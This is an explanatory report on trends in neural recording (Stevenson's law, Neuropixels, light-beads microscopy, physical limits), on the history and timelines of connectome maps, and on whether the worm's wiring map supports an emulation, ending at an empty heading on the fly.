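In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from about five decades and noted how many neurons each had recorded simultaneously. According to Musacchio, in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, they plotted the largest numbers reported in each period on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth makes a straight line. The points fell roughly on a line, with the number of neurons doubling every 7.4 ± 0.4 years.

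Musacchio includes optical recordings among the 56 studies. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) reused the data in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, but treated all the original points as electrode recordings. Stevenson still keeps the list on his lab's web page, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, which covers only electrophysiology, and asks readers to email him any data points he has missed.

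A trend line based on the largest recordings shows what the most ambitious laboratories can do, which may be far more than standard equipment allows. In 2010, the best probes from the main manufacturers recorded roughly 100 neurons at a time, according to an engineer's account in StatNano (2022). A few years later, a group at Duke University recorded about 500 at a time in monkeys by painstakingly inserting bundles of thin electrodes.

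Stevenson and Kording expected that if the trend continued, physiologists would record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years, or by 2026. They also raised the idea of recording all of the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain, which they granted sounded absurd, but they pointed out that extrapolations of computing had once sounded absurd too. If the trend is extended from there, a whole mouse brain could be recorded in about 2145 and a whole human brain in about 2220.

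Kording did not like his own result. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011), he compared the line with trends in computer speed and DNA sequencing, which were both far steeper. He later told MIT Technology Review, in an article reprinted by the Kavli Nanoscience Institute, that "everyone in neuroscience wants to see Stevenson's law die."

### The line was too slow

At 7.4 years per doubling, the number of neurons recorded at once grows about fourfold in fifteen years, so a forecast of 1,000 neurons in 2026 implies about 250 in 2011. That was a fair starting point, since *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) also gave about 250 neurons as the capacity of electrode arrays.

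Electrodes passed 1,000 neurons at least four years earlier than predicted. Medical Xpress (2022) described an Allen Institute experiment in which six probes recorded more than a thousand neurons in a mouse during a visual task. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the number had reached several thousand by 2025.

If "several thousand" means 5,000, the number of neurons recorded at once rose 20-fold in 14 years, doubling about every 3.2 years. The 2011 trend, which doubled every 7.4 years, would not have reached 5,000 until about 2043. Starting from Duke's 500 neurons instead of 250 makes the growth tenfold and the doubling time 4.2 years, still much shorter than the 2011 trend's.

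Musacchio concludes that the core prediction "has largely held", because recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine. This is true if the prediction was that researchers would reach 1,000 by 2026. But anyone using the trend line to forecast recordings from a larger brain would have relied on its slope, which was wrong by a factor of about two.

### Refitting the line

Stevenson later shortened his estimate of the doubling time to six years, though his web page still gives "approximately every 7 years". In April 2021, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault refitted the electrode data on his blog, xcorr, using the updated list that Urai and colleagues had released. He got 4.5 years using a Poisson regression, which gives more weight to large counts and therefore to recent ones. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the counts and weights every point equally.

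He then tried a model in which the doubling time shrinks. This fitted the data better and put the doubling time in 2021 at 3.6 years. For optical imaging he got slightly less than two years, which he attributed to the phone and telecommunications industries making good light sensors very cheap. Stevenson re-ran the electrode analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

The projected date of a whole-brain recording depends heavily on the choice of fit. The last column below extends each trend to the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, starting from 5,000 neurons in 2025 for electrodes and one million in 2021 for imaging.

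| Fit | Doubling time | Whole mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 years | 2127 |
| Stevenson's later update | 6 years | 2108 |
| Stevenson's 2021 re-analysis | 4.5–5.6 years | 2087–2102 |
| Mineault, electrodes | 3.6 years | 2075 |
| Mineault, imaging | about 2 years | 2033 |

Urai and colleagues made a similar extrapolation in 2021, which they called speculative, and got a range of two decades to more than a century.

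Mineault's model also projects an average of a million neurons recorded by electrode in 2045. That projection depends on growth accelerating further. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 years, a 1,000-neuron recording in 2021 would grow to only about 100,000 neurons by 2045. He noted that ceilings or new kinds of technology could make the result much lower or higher.

### Neuropixels and light-beads microscopy

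In older electrode arrays, each recording site generally needed its own wire out of the brain to amplifiers outside the skull, so recording more neurons meant inserting more wires. Neuropixels probes, introduced in 2017, are silicon chips with built-in circuits that amplify the signals, digitise them and send many of them down a shared connection. The first version has 960 recording sites along a shank 70 micrometres wide and 20 thick. It reads 384 of them at once (Chen and Pesaran, 2021, *Improving scalability in systems neuroscience*), and the researcher chooses which ones.

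The number of sites differs from the number of neurons recorded because several neighbouring sites usually pick up the same neuron, and each site picks up several neurons. Software must assign each spike to a cell, a step called spike sorting. The Allen Institute's six probes could read 2,304 sites at once and recorded somewhat more than a thousand neurons, or about one for every two sites.

Later versions improved other things besides the count. Neuropixels 2.0 is small enough to leave in place, and a graduate student at University College London recorded from some of her mice for more than 300 days, according to the Simons Foundation (2021). *Ultra high density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings* (2025) reports that Neuropixels Ultra, which has much more closely spaced sites, more than doubled the number of neurons detected in mouse visual cortex.

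Stevenson and Kording could hardly have seen this in their data, because most of their points came from decades in which each extra recording site required an extra wire. Neuropixels largely removed that requirement by using manufacturing methods from the chip industry.

Optical recording grew even faster, from a few thousand neurons in 2008 to about a million in 2021. The 2021 recording used light-beads microscopy. An ordinary two-photon microscope moves a focused laser spot through the tissue and measures one point at a time. Light-beads microscopy splits each laser pulse into a column of spots at different depths, which arrive a few nanoseconds apart. The depth of each signal can be worked out from its arrival time, so one pass of the laser covers many depths. Chen and Pesaran report that this method recorded about a million neurons in a block of mouse cortex measuring 5.4 × 6 × 0.5 mm,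 at about two frames a second. That is about a tenth of the neurons in the mouse's cortex and slightly more than 1% of those in its brain.

### What counts as a recorded neuron

The electrode and imaging trends both count "neurons recorded", but the two methods capture very different information. An electrode detects each spike, whereas light-beads microscopy measures a neuron's calcium only once every 500 milliseconds. If the indicator's glow halves every 150 milliseconds and a neuron fires just after one frame, the glow fades to about a tenth of its peak by the next. A strong burst would still show up, but a single spike could easily be lost in the noise, and neither could be timed precisely.

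Microscopes can film faster if they film fewer cells. Chen and Pesaran describe this as a trade-off between sampling frequency and the number of neurons. Experiments that set a record for one therefore usually do poorly on the other.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore track what they call the instantaneous information rate. They multiply the number of neurons recorded simultaneously by the number of times per second that the method can usefully measure each one, up to a maximum of 200. Without this cap, the rate for electrodes would count all of the more than ten thousand voltage samples they take each second, most of which are used to tell one cell's spikes from another's.

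Applying their formula to some of the recordings above changes the picture considerably:

| Recording | Neurons | Measurements per second | Information rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode arrays, 2013 | 250 | 200 (capped) | 50,000 |
| Calcium imaging of a larval zebrafish, 2013 | 80,000 | 0.8 | 64,000 |
| Electrodes, 2025 | 5,000 | 200 (capped) | 1 million |
| Light-beads microscopy in a mouse, 2021 | 1 million | 2 | 2 million |
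| Every neuron in a mouse brain | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |

The zebrafish recording covered over 300 times as many neurons as the electrode arrays of the same year, but its information rate was only slightly higher. Similarly, the million-neuron recording has an information rate equivalent to that of an electrode recording of 10,000 neurons.

On this measure, Zanichelli and colleagues find about a hundredfold improvement since 2008, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Recording every neuron in a mouse would take a 7,000-fold improvement over the light-beads result. If the light-beads rate was still about the best in 2025, the trend would reach that level in the late 2050s, about 25 years later than the trend in the number of neurons imaged.

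The information rate does not measure bits, despite its name. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that a neuron averaging five spikes a second produces at most about 45 bits a second, however often an instrument samples it. They also argue that capturing the fastest spike trains requires 1,000 samples a second, and setting the measure's cap at that rate would make the electrodes' score five times higher. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also leaves out how long a recording lasts. Most recordings last minutes to hours, which is at most a hundredth of the animal's life.

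Recording more neurons also brings diminishing returns, at least for predicting a neuron's spikes from the activity of the other neurons in the recording. In the models Stevenson and Kording tested, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded, so each doubling added about the same amount. Exponential growth in the number recorded would therefore produce only linear growth in accuracy. They expected this pattern to change once recordings captured most of a neuron's inputs, but no mammalian recording is close to that.

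### No complete recording of any animal

By 2025, nobody had recorded 90% of an animal's neurons simultaneously and individually. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the closest recordings covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*. The zebrafish figure had barely changed since 2013, when a recording also covered about 80%.

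The worm is a useful check on the trend lines because it has only about 300 neurons, fewer than researchers can record in a mouse with a few probes. The difficulty of recording all of them therefore has little to do with how many neurons an instrument can record. A forecaster who divided an animal's neuron count by the current record would have concluded that a complete worm recording was possible decades ago.

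Some neuroscientists consider the goal already met. Rafael Yuste of Columbia University told the Science Media Centre Spain that researchers had used optical methods to record all the activity of all the neurons in hydra (a tiny freshwater animal) and larval zebrafish. His standard is much looser than that of Zanichelli and colleagues. A recording that covers most of the brain about once a second may show which regions take part in a behaviour, but it misses a fifth of the cells and the timing of nearly every spike.

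### The Brain Activity Map targets

In 2012, Yuste and other scientists proposed the Brain Activity Map, a large public project modelled on the Human Genome Project. The proposal helped inspire the US government's BRAIN Initiative. According to Harvard Magazine's *Mapping the Way to a Brain Survey*, they suggested starting with the medulla of the fruit fly, a part of the brain with 15,000 neurons, and working up to several million neurons in a mammal.

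The dated targets appeared the next year. Alivisatos, Chun and colleagues (2013), in *The Brain Activity Map*, wrote that it should be possible to monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons within 5 years and at least ten times as many by year 10. By year 15, they expected to observe a million neurons by much less invasive methods. They wanted tools that worked at "cellular and millisecond resolution", so the targets have two possible scores:

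| Target | Calcium imaging | Methods that show single spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands by 2018 | Met in 2013, in larval zebrafish | Missed; voltage imaging got there by about 2025 |
| At least ten times as many by 2023 | Met by 2021, in mouse cortex | Missed |
| 1 million by 2028 | Number met by 2021 | Not met as of 2025, when the most was tens of thousands |

The forecast was cautious about the number of neurons. Researchers met the five-year target in the year it was published and reached a million neurons seven years early. But Alivisatos and colleagues had set out to record single spikes, and by that standard the forecast was much too optimistic. Progress on single spikes came from voltage imaging, which went from recording hundreds of neurons in 2008 to tens of thousands in 2025, mainly in the transparent larval zebrafish. Meeting the final target would take another 10- to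 100-fold increase by 2028. Electrodes, the only established method for recording spikes deep in a mammal's brain, would need to record about 200 times as many neurons as they do now.

In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA set an even harder target, offering $60 million to develop, within four years, wireless devices not much larger than a nickel that could record a million neurons in humans. Calcium imaging did not qualify because it does not record spikes as they occur. Michael Roukes, a Caltech physicist who had helped to propose the Brain Activity Map, called the schedule "extremely aggressive" but compared it favourably to a moon shot. Five years after the deadline, electrodes were still recording several thousand neurons.

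These targets reflected what their supporters wanted to fund more than any trend. In 2013, a forecaster using the 7.4-year doubling trend would have expected electrodes to record about 1,000 neurons by 2028. That forecast was too low, but much closer to what electrodes have achieved than the target of a million.

### Physical limits

Marblestone and colleagues worked out what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain 1,000 times a second. They allowed a recording method to warm the brain by no more than 2°C and displace no more than 1% of its volume. They described the 1% as a first guess, since nobody had established how much displacement a brain could tolerate.

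An electrode can record only the neurons close to it. The voltage from a spike falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) roughly every 28 micrometres. Right next to a neuron, the signal is at most about 100 times the background noise, so it falls to the noise level within 28 × ln(100), or about 130 micrometres. Reducing the noise tenfold extends the range only to about 190 micrometres.

If each recording site could detect neurons up to 130 micrometres away, about 130,000 sites would cover a mouse brain. But each site would pick up about 800 neurons, whose signals would overlap too much to separate. Marblestone and colleagues put the theoretical limit at around 100 neurons per site, and thought existing software could separate about 10 at best. At 10 per site, recording a whole mouse brain would take 7.5 million sites.

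Current Neuropixels probes could not read 7.5 million sites without destroying the brain. That would take almost 20,000 probes, which would displace about a quarter of the brain. A shank of the original width and thickness, inserted 4 mm deep, displaces about 0.0056 mm³, so about 750 of them would use up the 1% of brain volume allowed. Together they could read about 290,000 sites, or 0.4% of the mouse's neurons at one neuron per site.

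Marblestone and colleagues calculated that 7.5 million separate wires would fit within the 1% if the wires were thinner, with a radius of about 200 nanometres, which manufacturers can already achieve on chips. They concluded that displaced volume was unlikely to be the fundamental limit. The harder problem is getting millions of such wires into a brain without breaking them or cutting its blood supply. Any electronics placed inside the brain would also have to use 100 to 1,000 times less energy than those of 2013 to avoid overheating it.

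Kleinfeld and colleagues were more optimistic in *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron* (2019). They considered the strength of materials, the expected signal and noise, the space between cells and the heat produced, and concluded that engineers should be able to build rigid electrodes that record essentially every neuron in the cortex. These electrodes would require materials that probe makers do not normally use, and they would not cover the rest of the brain. Still, the paper makes a serious case that engineering sets the limit for electrodes.

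The limits on light look harder to avoid. Visible and near-infrared light travels only 25 to 200 micrometres through brain tissue before scattering. Two-photon microscopes partly get around this by using infrared light, which penetrates further, and by exciting only the point where the laser comes to a focus. But each neuron needs at least one laser pulse per frame, and the pulses heat the brain. Marblestone and colleagues estimated the heating for a mouse like this:

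- about 100 million neurons × 1,000 frames a second × 0.1 billionths of a joule per pulse = 10 watts
- the most a mouse brain can absorb continuously without warming by more than 2°C = about 0.04 watts

The laser would deliver 250 times too much power. A whole mouse gives off less than one watt.

The same calculation shows why the number of neurons imaged has grown so much faster than the number recorded spike by spike. If one pulse per neuron is enough, the heat limit of 0.04 watts allows about four frames a second for the whole brain. The million-neuron recording ran at two frames a second. Heat would therefore not necessarily stop researchers from filming an entire mouse brain slowly, although scattering might. Heat does rule out using this method to film every neuron fast enough to catch single spikes. Much brighter indicators could cut the power needed for that to around 0.1 watts, which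 is still more than twice the limit.

To get around scattering, Roukes suggested inserting into the brain narrow silicon shanks that would both emit light and detect it from nearby cells, but these would again displace tissue. Others have tried to measure how a given piece of tissue scatters light and shape the beam to compensate. The scattering changes over time, so the correction may have to be faster than the imaging.

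In 2011, Kording proposed recording neurons without wires or microscopes. An engineered enzyme inside each neuron would copy a strand of DNA and make more mistakes when the cell was active. Researchers could later read this record by sequencing the DNA. The number of neurons recorded would depend on the cost of sequencing, which had fallen faster than the cost of computing. Marblestone and colleagues found that such a molecular recorder appeared physically possible, but as of 2013 nobody had demonstrated one in neurons. To match the timing of an electrode, the recorder would also need a way to mark the time on each strand, because enzymes copy DNA at an irregular speed.

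## Which brain maps arrived, and when they were expected

Improvements in instruments matter to a forecaster mainly because of the maps they make possible. Researchers have finished few enough of these maps to list the main ones:

| Map | Published | Neurons | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | about 300 | By hand |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | about 3,000 | By hand |
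| Adult female fruit fly, brain | October 2024 | 139,255 | Software, then proofreading |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | June 2026 | about 160,000 | Software, then proofreading |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | 166,691 | Software, then proofreading |

The worm's brain map remained the largest for 37 years. The team that surpassed it imaged nearly 5,000 slices of a fly larva's brain and then traced the neurons manually, according to The Scientist's *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement*. The first tenfold increase in the size of the largest map therefore came without automatic segmentation. The next increase, about 46-fold, depended on automatic segmentation and took less than two years.

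Other teams have mapped small marine larvae. Peixoto's *cintestinalis* catalogues a 2016 map of a sea squirt's brain, and *Whole-body connectome of a segmented annelid larva* (Verasztó, Jasek and colleagues, 2025) presents a map of a marine worm. Neither map was the largest of its time.

Two teams say they were first to map an adult fly's brain and nerve cord together. A Harvard and Princeton team published its map of a female fly in *Nature* on 8 June 2026, and AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) called it a first. The other team's map, of a male fly, appeared in *Cell* three months later, but that team had released it in October 2025. The female map was still in progress then, according to Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). A forecast about "the first map" can be off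 by most of a year because nobody agreed in advance which release would count.

### What a finished map leaves out

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the paper on the male fly, calls a map finished when people have proofread and annotated essentially all its neurons. A draft is a map that software has segmented but people have only partly proofread.

Even a finished map lacks many connections. In flies, one sending site usually faces several receiving sites, and the software found 312 million receiving sites in the male fly. Proofread neurons account for 94% of the sending sites but only 42% of the receiving ones, which tend to be on thinner branches. Both ends belong to proofread neurons in 40.1% of connections, or about 125 million, close to the 124 million in WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The other 187 million or so have at least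 one end on a loose fragment.

The male map is at least as complete as earlier fly maps. Most of its 84.6 million loose fragments contain very few synapses, so losing any one of them changes little. But its list of neurons is much closer to complete than its list of connections.

The neuron count also depends on whether it includes sensory axons that enter from the body, whose cell bodies lie outside the mapped tissue. The male total includes them. Software detected only 141,780 neuronal nuclei inside the tissue.

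### From images to a published map

More than six years passed between imaging the female fly brain and publishing its map in a journal. Fly Research Portal's *HHMI Janelia Research Campus announces complete Drosophila brain imaged at nanoscale resolution* (2018) announced the images that July. Two fast electron microscopes had photographed 7,062 sections. A year later, Google had traced the neurons automatically, as Li and Maitin-Shepard described in *An Interactive, Automated 3D Reconstruction of a Fly Brain* (2019). Most of the remaining time was spent on corrections and labels. According to FlyWire, the project that organised this work, proofreading began in 2019.

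| Stage | Female brain | Male brain and nerve cord |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Complete by July 2018 | 13 months on seven microscopes; first part complete by about October 2022 |
| Proofreading | From 2019; 33 person-years | Three years; 44 person-years |
| First public version | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Journal publication | October 2024 | September 2026 |
| Images to publication | Just over 6 years | At least 3 years 11 months |

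The October 2022 date is an estimate. Proofreading took three years, so at least some of the images must have been ready three years before the release. The team imaged the right half of the brain, the left half and the nerve cord as separate volumes, and proofreaders started on the earlier volumes before the later ones were ready. The last images may therefore be from after October 2022, which would shorten the lag for that part of the map.

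The male map progressed faster because of staffing, even though each neuron took slightly longer to proofread. Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, had 29 proofreaders on the male map, most of them with experience from earlier maps, and they put in about 15 person-years of work each year. The scattered laboratories and volunteers working on the female map put in perhaps seven or eight. A forecaster could not have predicted how many proofreaders each project would have from trends in microscopes or software.

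### The zebrafish and the mouse in late 2026

Of the animals still without a complete brain map, the larval zebrafish is the closest to having one. In 2022, Svara and colleagues produced the first electron microscope images of a whole vertebrate brain, apart from the retinas, sharp enough for a complete wiring diagram. According to a commentary copied to a FlyWire forum, *Whole ZFish brain imaged at EM*, a full map was "now within reach".

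*A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) presented the next dataset, from a different fish. The dataset has more than 180,000 cell bodies and 30 million synapses, with over 40,000 neurons identified as excitatory or inhibitory using fluorescent labels. Google Research's *Open datasets* describes it as containing several complete circuits but "not a comprehensive brain map".

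Janelia, Harvard and Google finished a draft map of a third fish in 2026. It covers about 140,000 neurons in a six-day-old larva whose brain activity the researchers had recorded beforehand. Google calls this the first complete connectome of a vertebrate, but Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* says the work is not yet complete and annotators are still working on it, with about 35 person-years of annotation planned. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 30 minutes per neuron, almost the same as for the flies.

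By the standard of the table above, the zebrafish map is therefore still a draft. Outside researchers can use it now if they agree not to submit papers based on it before December 2027. Whether a prediction of a zebrafish connectome "by 2026" was correct depends on whether a draft counts.

The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain is still the MICrONS cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (2026) still gives about a cubic millimetre as the upper limit for images that show synapses. The two American projects to image 10 mm³, both part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme BRAIN CONNECTS, are due in about 2028 and would raise the share to 2–3%.

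### How the expectations turned out

The male fly offers the clearest test of a mapping team's forecast. In January 2020, Janelia's FlyEM group had just released the "hemibrain", a map of about a third of a female fly's brain with some 25,000 neurons. Stephen Plaza, who led the group, told Scientific American (*Largest Brain Wiring Diagram to Date Is Published*) that he expected a map of the full nervous system within two years. The first release took five years and nine months.

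Plaza's estimate allowed little time for the work that followed. Imaging took 13 months and proofreading took three years, which would be about four years if done back to back. Some of the work overlapped, but cutting the tissue, aligning the images and identifying cell types also took time. The work took this long even though the team had just finished a smaller map with the same kind of microscope.

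Expectations for the mouse have mostly been vaguer. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 commentary, argued for a complete map and said it could be biology's largest project by data size, at roughly a million terabytes. The project would need enough microscopes imaging in parallel to finish "in years as opposed to decades". It would also require staining nearly a cubic centimetre of brain evenly and sectioning it without losses. Five years later, Collins and colleagues wrote that mouse connectomes "could soon come within reach", with human ones more distant.

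The table below lists these expectations with several from earlier sections. Each verdict uses the latest date the forecast allows. "Late" means that date passed before the map arrived, and "open" means the date is still ahead or the forecaster gave none.

| Made in | Expectation | Latest date | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Merkle: fully automatic analysis of a cube of tissue 0.1 mm wide | about 1999 | People still correct the software's errors | Late |
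| 1989 | Merkle: a human brain map costs under $1 billion | 2009 | The microscopes alone would cost at least $15 billion | Late |
| 2008 | Kurzweil: complete maps of the human brain's "computationally relevant features" | 2029 | Largest synapse-level sample is about 1 mm³ | Open |
| 2020 | Plaza: the whole fly nervous system | January 2022 | Released October 2025 | Late by 3 years 9 months |
| 2020 | *The Mind of a Mouse*: a mouse brain in years, given enough microscopes | none | Largest volume is about 1 mm³ | Open |
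| 2022 | Commentary on Svara and colleagues: a zebrafish map is within reach | none | Draft finished in 2026 | Met as a draft |
| 2023 | BRAIN CONNECTS teams: 10 mm³ of mouse brain | about 2028 | Under way | Open |
| 2023 | Wellcome's report: a whole mouse brain | 2038 | Largest volume is about 1 mm³ | Open |
| 2025 | E11 Bio: a mouse brain for $100 million | about 2030 | Barcoding tested in a pilot | Open |

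Some of these verdicts are debatable. Merkle was estimating what a human map would cost, so the verdict depends on cost, regardless of whether anyone wanted such a map. His first forecast is more clearly late. Sebastian Seung's lab at Princeton, whose networks later traced the female fly, first applied convolutional networks (a kind of neural network suited to images) to electron microscopy in 2007, according to Seung Lab's *Welcome to the Connectomic Era*. Kurzweil's phrase is vague enough that he could count a much coarser map, and his deadline, "by the 2020s", strictly read, passed in 2020.

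No map in the table arrived earlier than forecast. This is weak evidence that mapping teams are habitually optimistic, because only one resolved forecast with a date came from a mapping team. That forecast was Plaza's, and the project was late. The open forecasts for the mouse will provide more evidence, since three of them have dates between 2028 and 2038.

### A line through the largest maps

A forecaster might ignore what the teams expected and extrapolate from the size of the largest complete map. It grew from about 300 neurons in 1986 to 166,691 in 2026. The calculation is short:

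- growth: 166,691 ÷ 300 = 556-fold, or 9.1 doublings
- doubling time: 40 years ÷ 9.1 = 4.4 years
- mouse: 70 million neurons is another 8.7 doublings, or 38 years, which gives 2064
- human: 86 billion neurons is another 19 doublings, or 83 years, which gives 2109

These dates look reasonable, and they are almost worthless. Two points always lie exactly on a line, so the fit gives no sign of whether growth was steady. Here it plainly wasn't. Choosing a different pair of maps from the same table gives very different answers:

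| Maps used | Doubling time | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (1986) and fly larva (2023) | 11.1 years | 2185 | 2299 |
| Female fly brain (2024) and male fly (2026) | 7.7 years | 2093 | 2172 |
| Worm (1986) and male fly (2026) | 4.4 years | 2064 | 2109 |
| Fly larva (2023) and male fly (2026) | 6 months | 2031 | 2036 |

The top row shows the forecast someone could have calculated in March 2023, when the larva map came out. On that trend line, a map the size of the female fly's brain would have arrived in about 2085, but the actual map was published by the end of 2024. A year before the larva map, the trend line would have been flat, because no map since the worm's in 1986 had been larger.

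The 7.7-year figure is also misleading, because most of the increase between the female brain and the male fly came from adding the nerve cord, which doesn't measure how quickly the technology improved.

Neuron counts also understate how much harder a mouse brain is to map. From the worm to the male fly, the volume of mapped tissue grew only 27-fold, from 0.002 to 0.054 mm³, doubling every 8.4 years. At that rate, a mouse brain would be mapped in about 2135, seven decades later than the date projected from neuron counts in the same maps. The 2135 date is probably too late, because the worm's figure is for its whole body, which understates the growth.

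More fundamentally, the size of the largest map depends on which animals people choose. Biologists map worms, flies and zebrafish because thousands of laboratories already study them. The 4.4-year line reaches a million neurons, about as many as a honeybee has, in 2037. But if nobody pays for a map of a bee or anything else between a fly and a mouse, no smooth curve will fit the record, because it will stay near its present level until someone finishes mapping a mouse brain and then jump about 400-fold.

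### How funding sets the dates

Staffing, which depends mostly on funding, explains much of the difference between the two fly maps. In principle, 33 trained people working full-time could have proofread the female brain in one year, and the map would have come out several years sooner with the same microscopes and software.

Steady support helped produce the male fly map. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute has backed the FlyEM group for more than a decade, and Britain's Medical Research Council and Wellcome helped to fund the map. The group kept its tools and experienced proofreaders from one project to the next, and it has already imaged a female nervous system.

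No one has yet made a comparable commitment to mapping a whole mouse brain. Advisers to the NIH's director named a mouse connectome as a "transformative project" before the hemibrain came out, but BRAIN CONNECTS, which followed in 2023, started with parts of the brain. Its $150 million budget is less than the Wellcome-commissioned report's estimate for imaging one mouse brain.

The report's timetable of 10 to 15 years is therefore better read as a duration than as a date. A project started in 2023 would finish between 2033 and 2038, while one started in 2028 would finish between 2038 and 2043 unless better software shortened the work. Proofreading is the most likely part to shrink, since programs such as PATHFINDER have already cut it so much. Imaging would still take about five years with 20 electron microscopes, so a project that began in 2028 with that equipment could hardly finish before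 2033, even if proofreading took no time. E11 Bio's goal of about 2030 depends on faster imaging with light.

Seung's lab, which helped make the fly maps, has also closed its image-analysis effort and handed the work of scaling up to a mouse brain to a company, Zetta AI. Davi Bock, who worked on the maps too, is now busy with his service for smaller projects and has decided not to look for another "Mount Everest" to map, according to The Transmitter.

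## Whether a map yields a working emulation

People who argue from instrument trends assume that researchers can build a working emulation of a brain once they have mapped it. The worm *C. elegans* is the obvious test, because biologists have had a map of its nervous system since 1986 and it has only about 300 neurons. Forty years later, nobody has shown that a model of the worm works the way the worm does.

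### Forty years with the worm's map

The 1986 map was less complete than its reputation suggests. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that it had a major gap in the ventral cord, the bundle of nerves that drives the worm's crawling. Earlier researchers had filled the gap by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the others. But even counting from 2011, modellers have had a nearly complete map for 15 years.

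OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, including its muscles. Its volunteers could easily put the wiring into a computer, but they lacked the numbers that a wiring map leaves out, such as the strength of each synapse. A modeller can choose values that make a simulated worm wriggle, but many different sets would work, so the wriggling is weak evidence that the chosen values are right. OpenWorm has produced useful models of the worm's body and neurons, but no validated emulation.

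David Dalrymple started another project, Nemaload, to collect the missing numbers. He planned to use optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light, to switch on neurons in living worms and record how other neurons reacted. In a 2011 comment on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he expected to finish in two to three years and would be extremely surprised if the problem was still open in 2020. He also admitted that, as a disciple of Kurzweil, he tended to choose dates that were much too early. Nemaload ended without producing a model, and the problem is still open.

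Dalrymple was right about which data were missing, but nobody published an experiment of this kind covering most of the worm's head until 2023, about nine years after he expected to finish the whole project.

More recent models fit the missing numbers to recordings. BAAIWorm, which researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, connects 136 model neurons to a body in simulated fluid, and the virtual worm zigzags towards food. Its developers adjusted the connection strengths until the activity of pairs of model neurons rose and fell together about as much as it does in the real ones. Matching recordings is a more demanding test than wriggling, but the model covers less than half of the worm's neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues require 90% for a "whole" brain.

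### How signals travel in a living worm

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested directly whether signals follow the wiring. The researchers engineered worms whose neurons fired in response to purple light and glowed when active. Every 30 seconds they switched on one neuron for up to half a second and filmed the rest of the head. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, about 6% of those measured, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

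Many pairs joined by a synapse failed that test, and some passed a separate test for having no connection in practice. Other pairs responded strongly even though the wiring suggested they should barely respond.

A signal can reach a neuron by many indirect routes, so synapse counts alone don't predict the response. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, using synapse counts as connection strengths and gene expression to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. They then stimulated the model's neurons in the same way as the worm's. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match, was below zero overall, so the predictions were worse than assigning every pair the same average response.

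Wrong connection strengths and signs explain only part of the mismatch between the map's predictions and the measurements. Strengths and signs are hard to infer from anatomy. For example, the neuron AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but in practice it excites AIY by releasing neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements, without adding any connections missing from the map. The match improved but was still poor.

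Some of the signals bypassed the synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. When the team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release these molecules normally, fewer pairs of neurons responded, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. The team found 53 pairs that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides, often within a second. The total number of pairs that use neuropeptides is probably higher, because many could use both routes.

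A wiring map can be misleading, as it was for the neuron RID. RID has few outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. These three types also have receptors for the peptides that RID makes.

Biologists can map some of this signalling separately. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps the worm's neuropeptide network. Faster electron microscopes would not have helped much, because the map depends on knowing which cells make which neuropeptides and receptors.

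The experiment has limitations. The worms were immobilised, and even when free to move, the engineered strain crawled at no more than a fifth of normal speed. The simulation relied on common assumptions about timing that could be wrong. The same pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial to the next, sometimes with the opposite sign, so no fixed set of connection strengths could have matched every trial. The problem may also be less severe in larger animals, since peptides drifting across a bigger brain might act more slowly or weakly.

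Still, a simulation built from the measurements predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than one built from the wiring. Modellers have since checked their simulations against the same data. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), for example, stimulates its simulated neurons one at a time and compares the results with Randi and colleagues' map.

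### What the fly's wiring predicts

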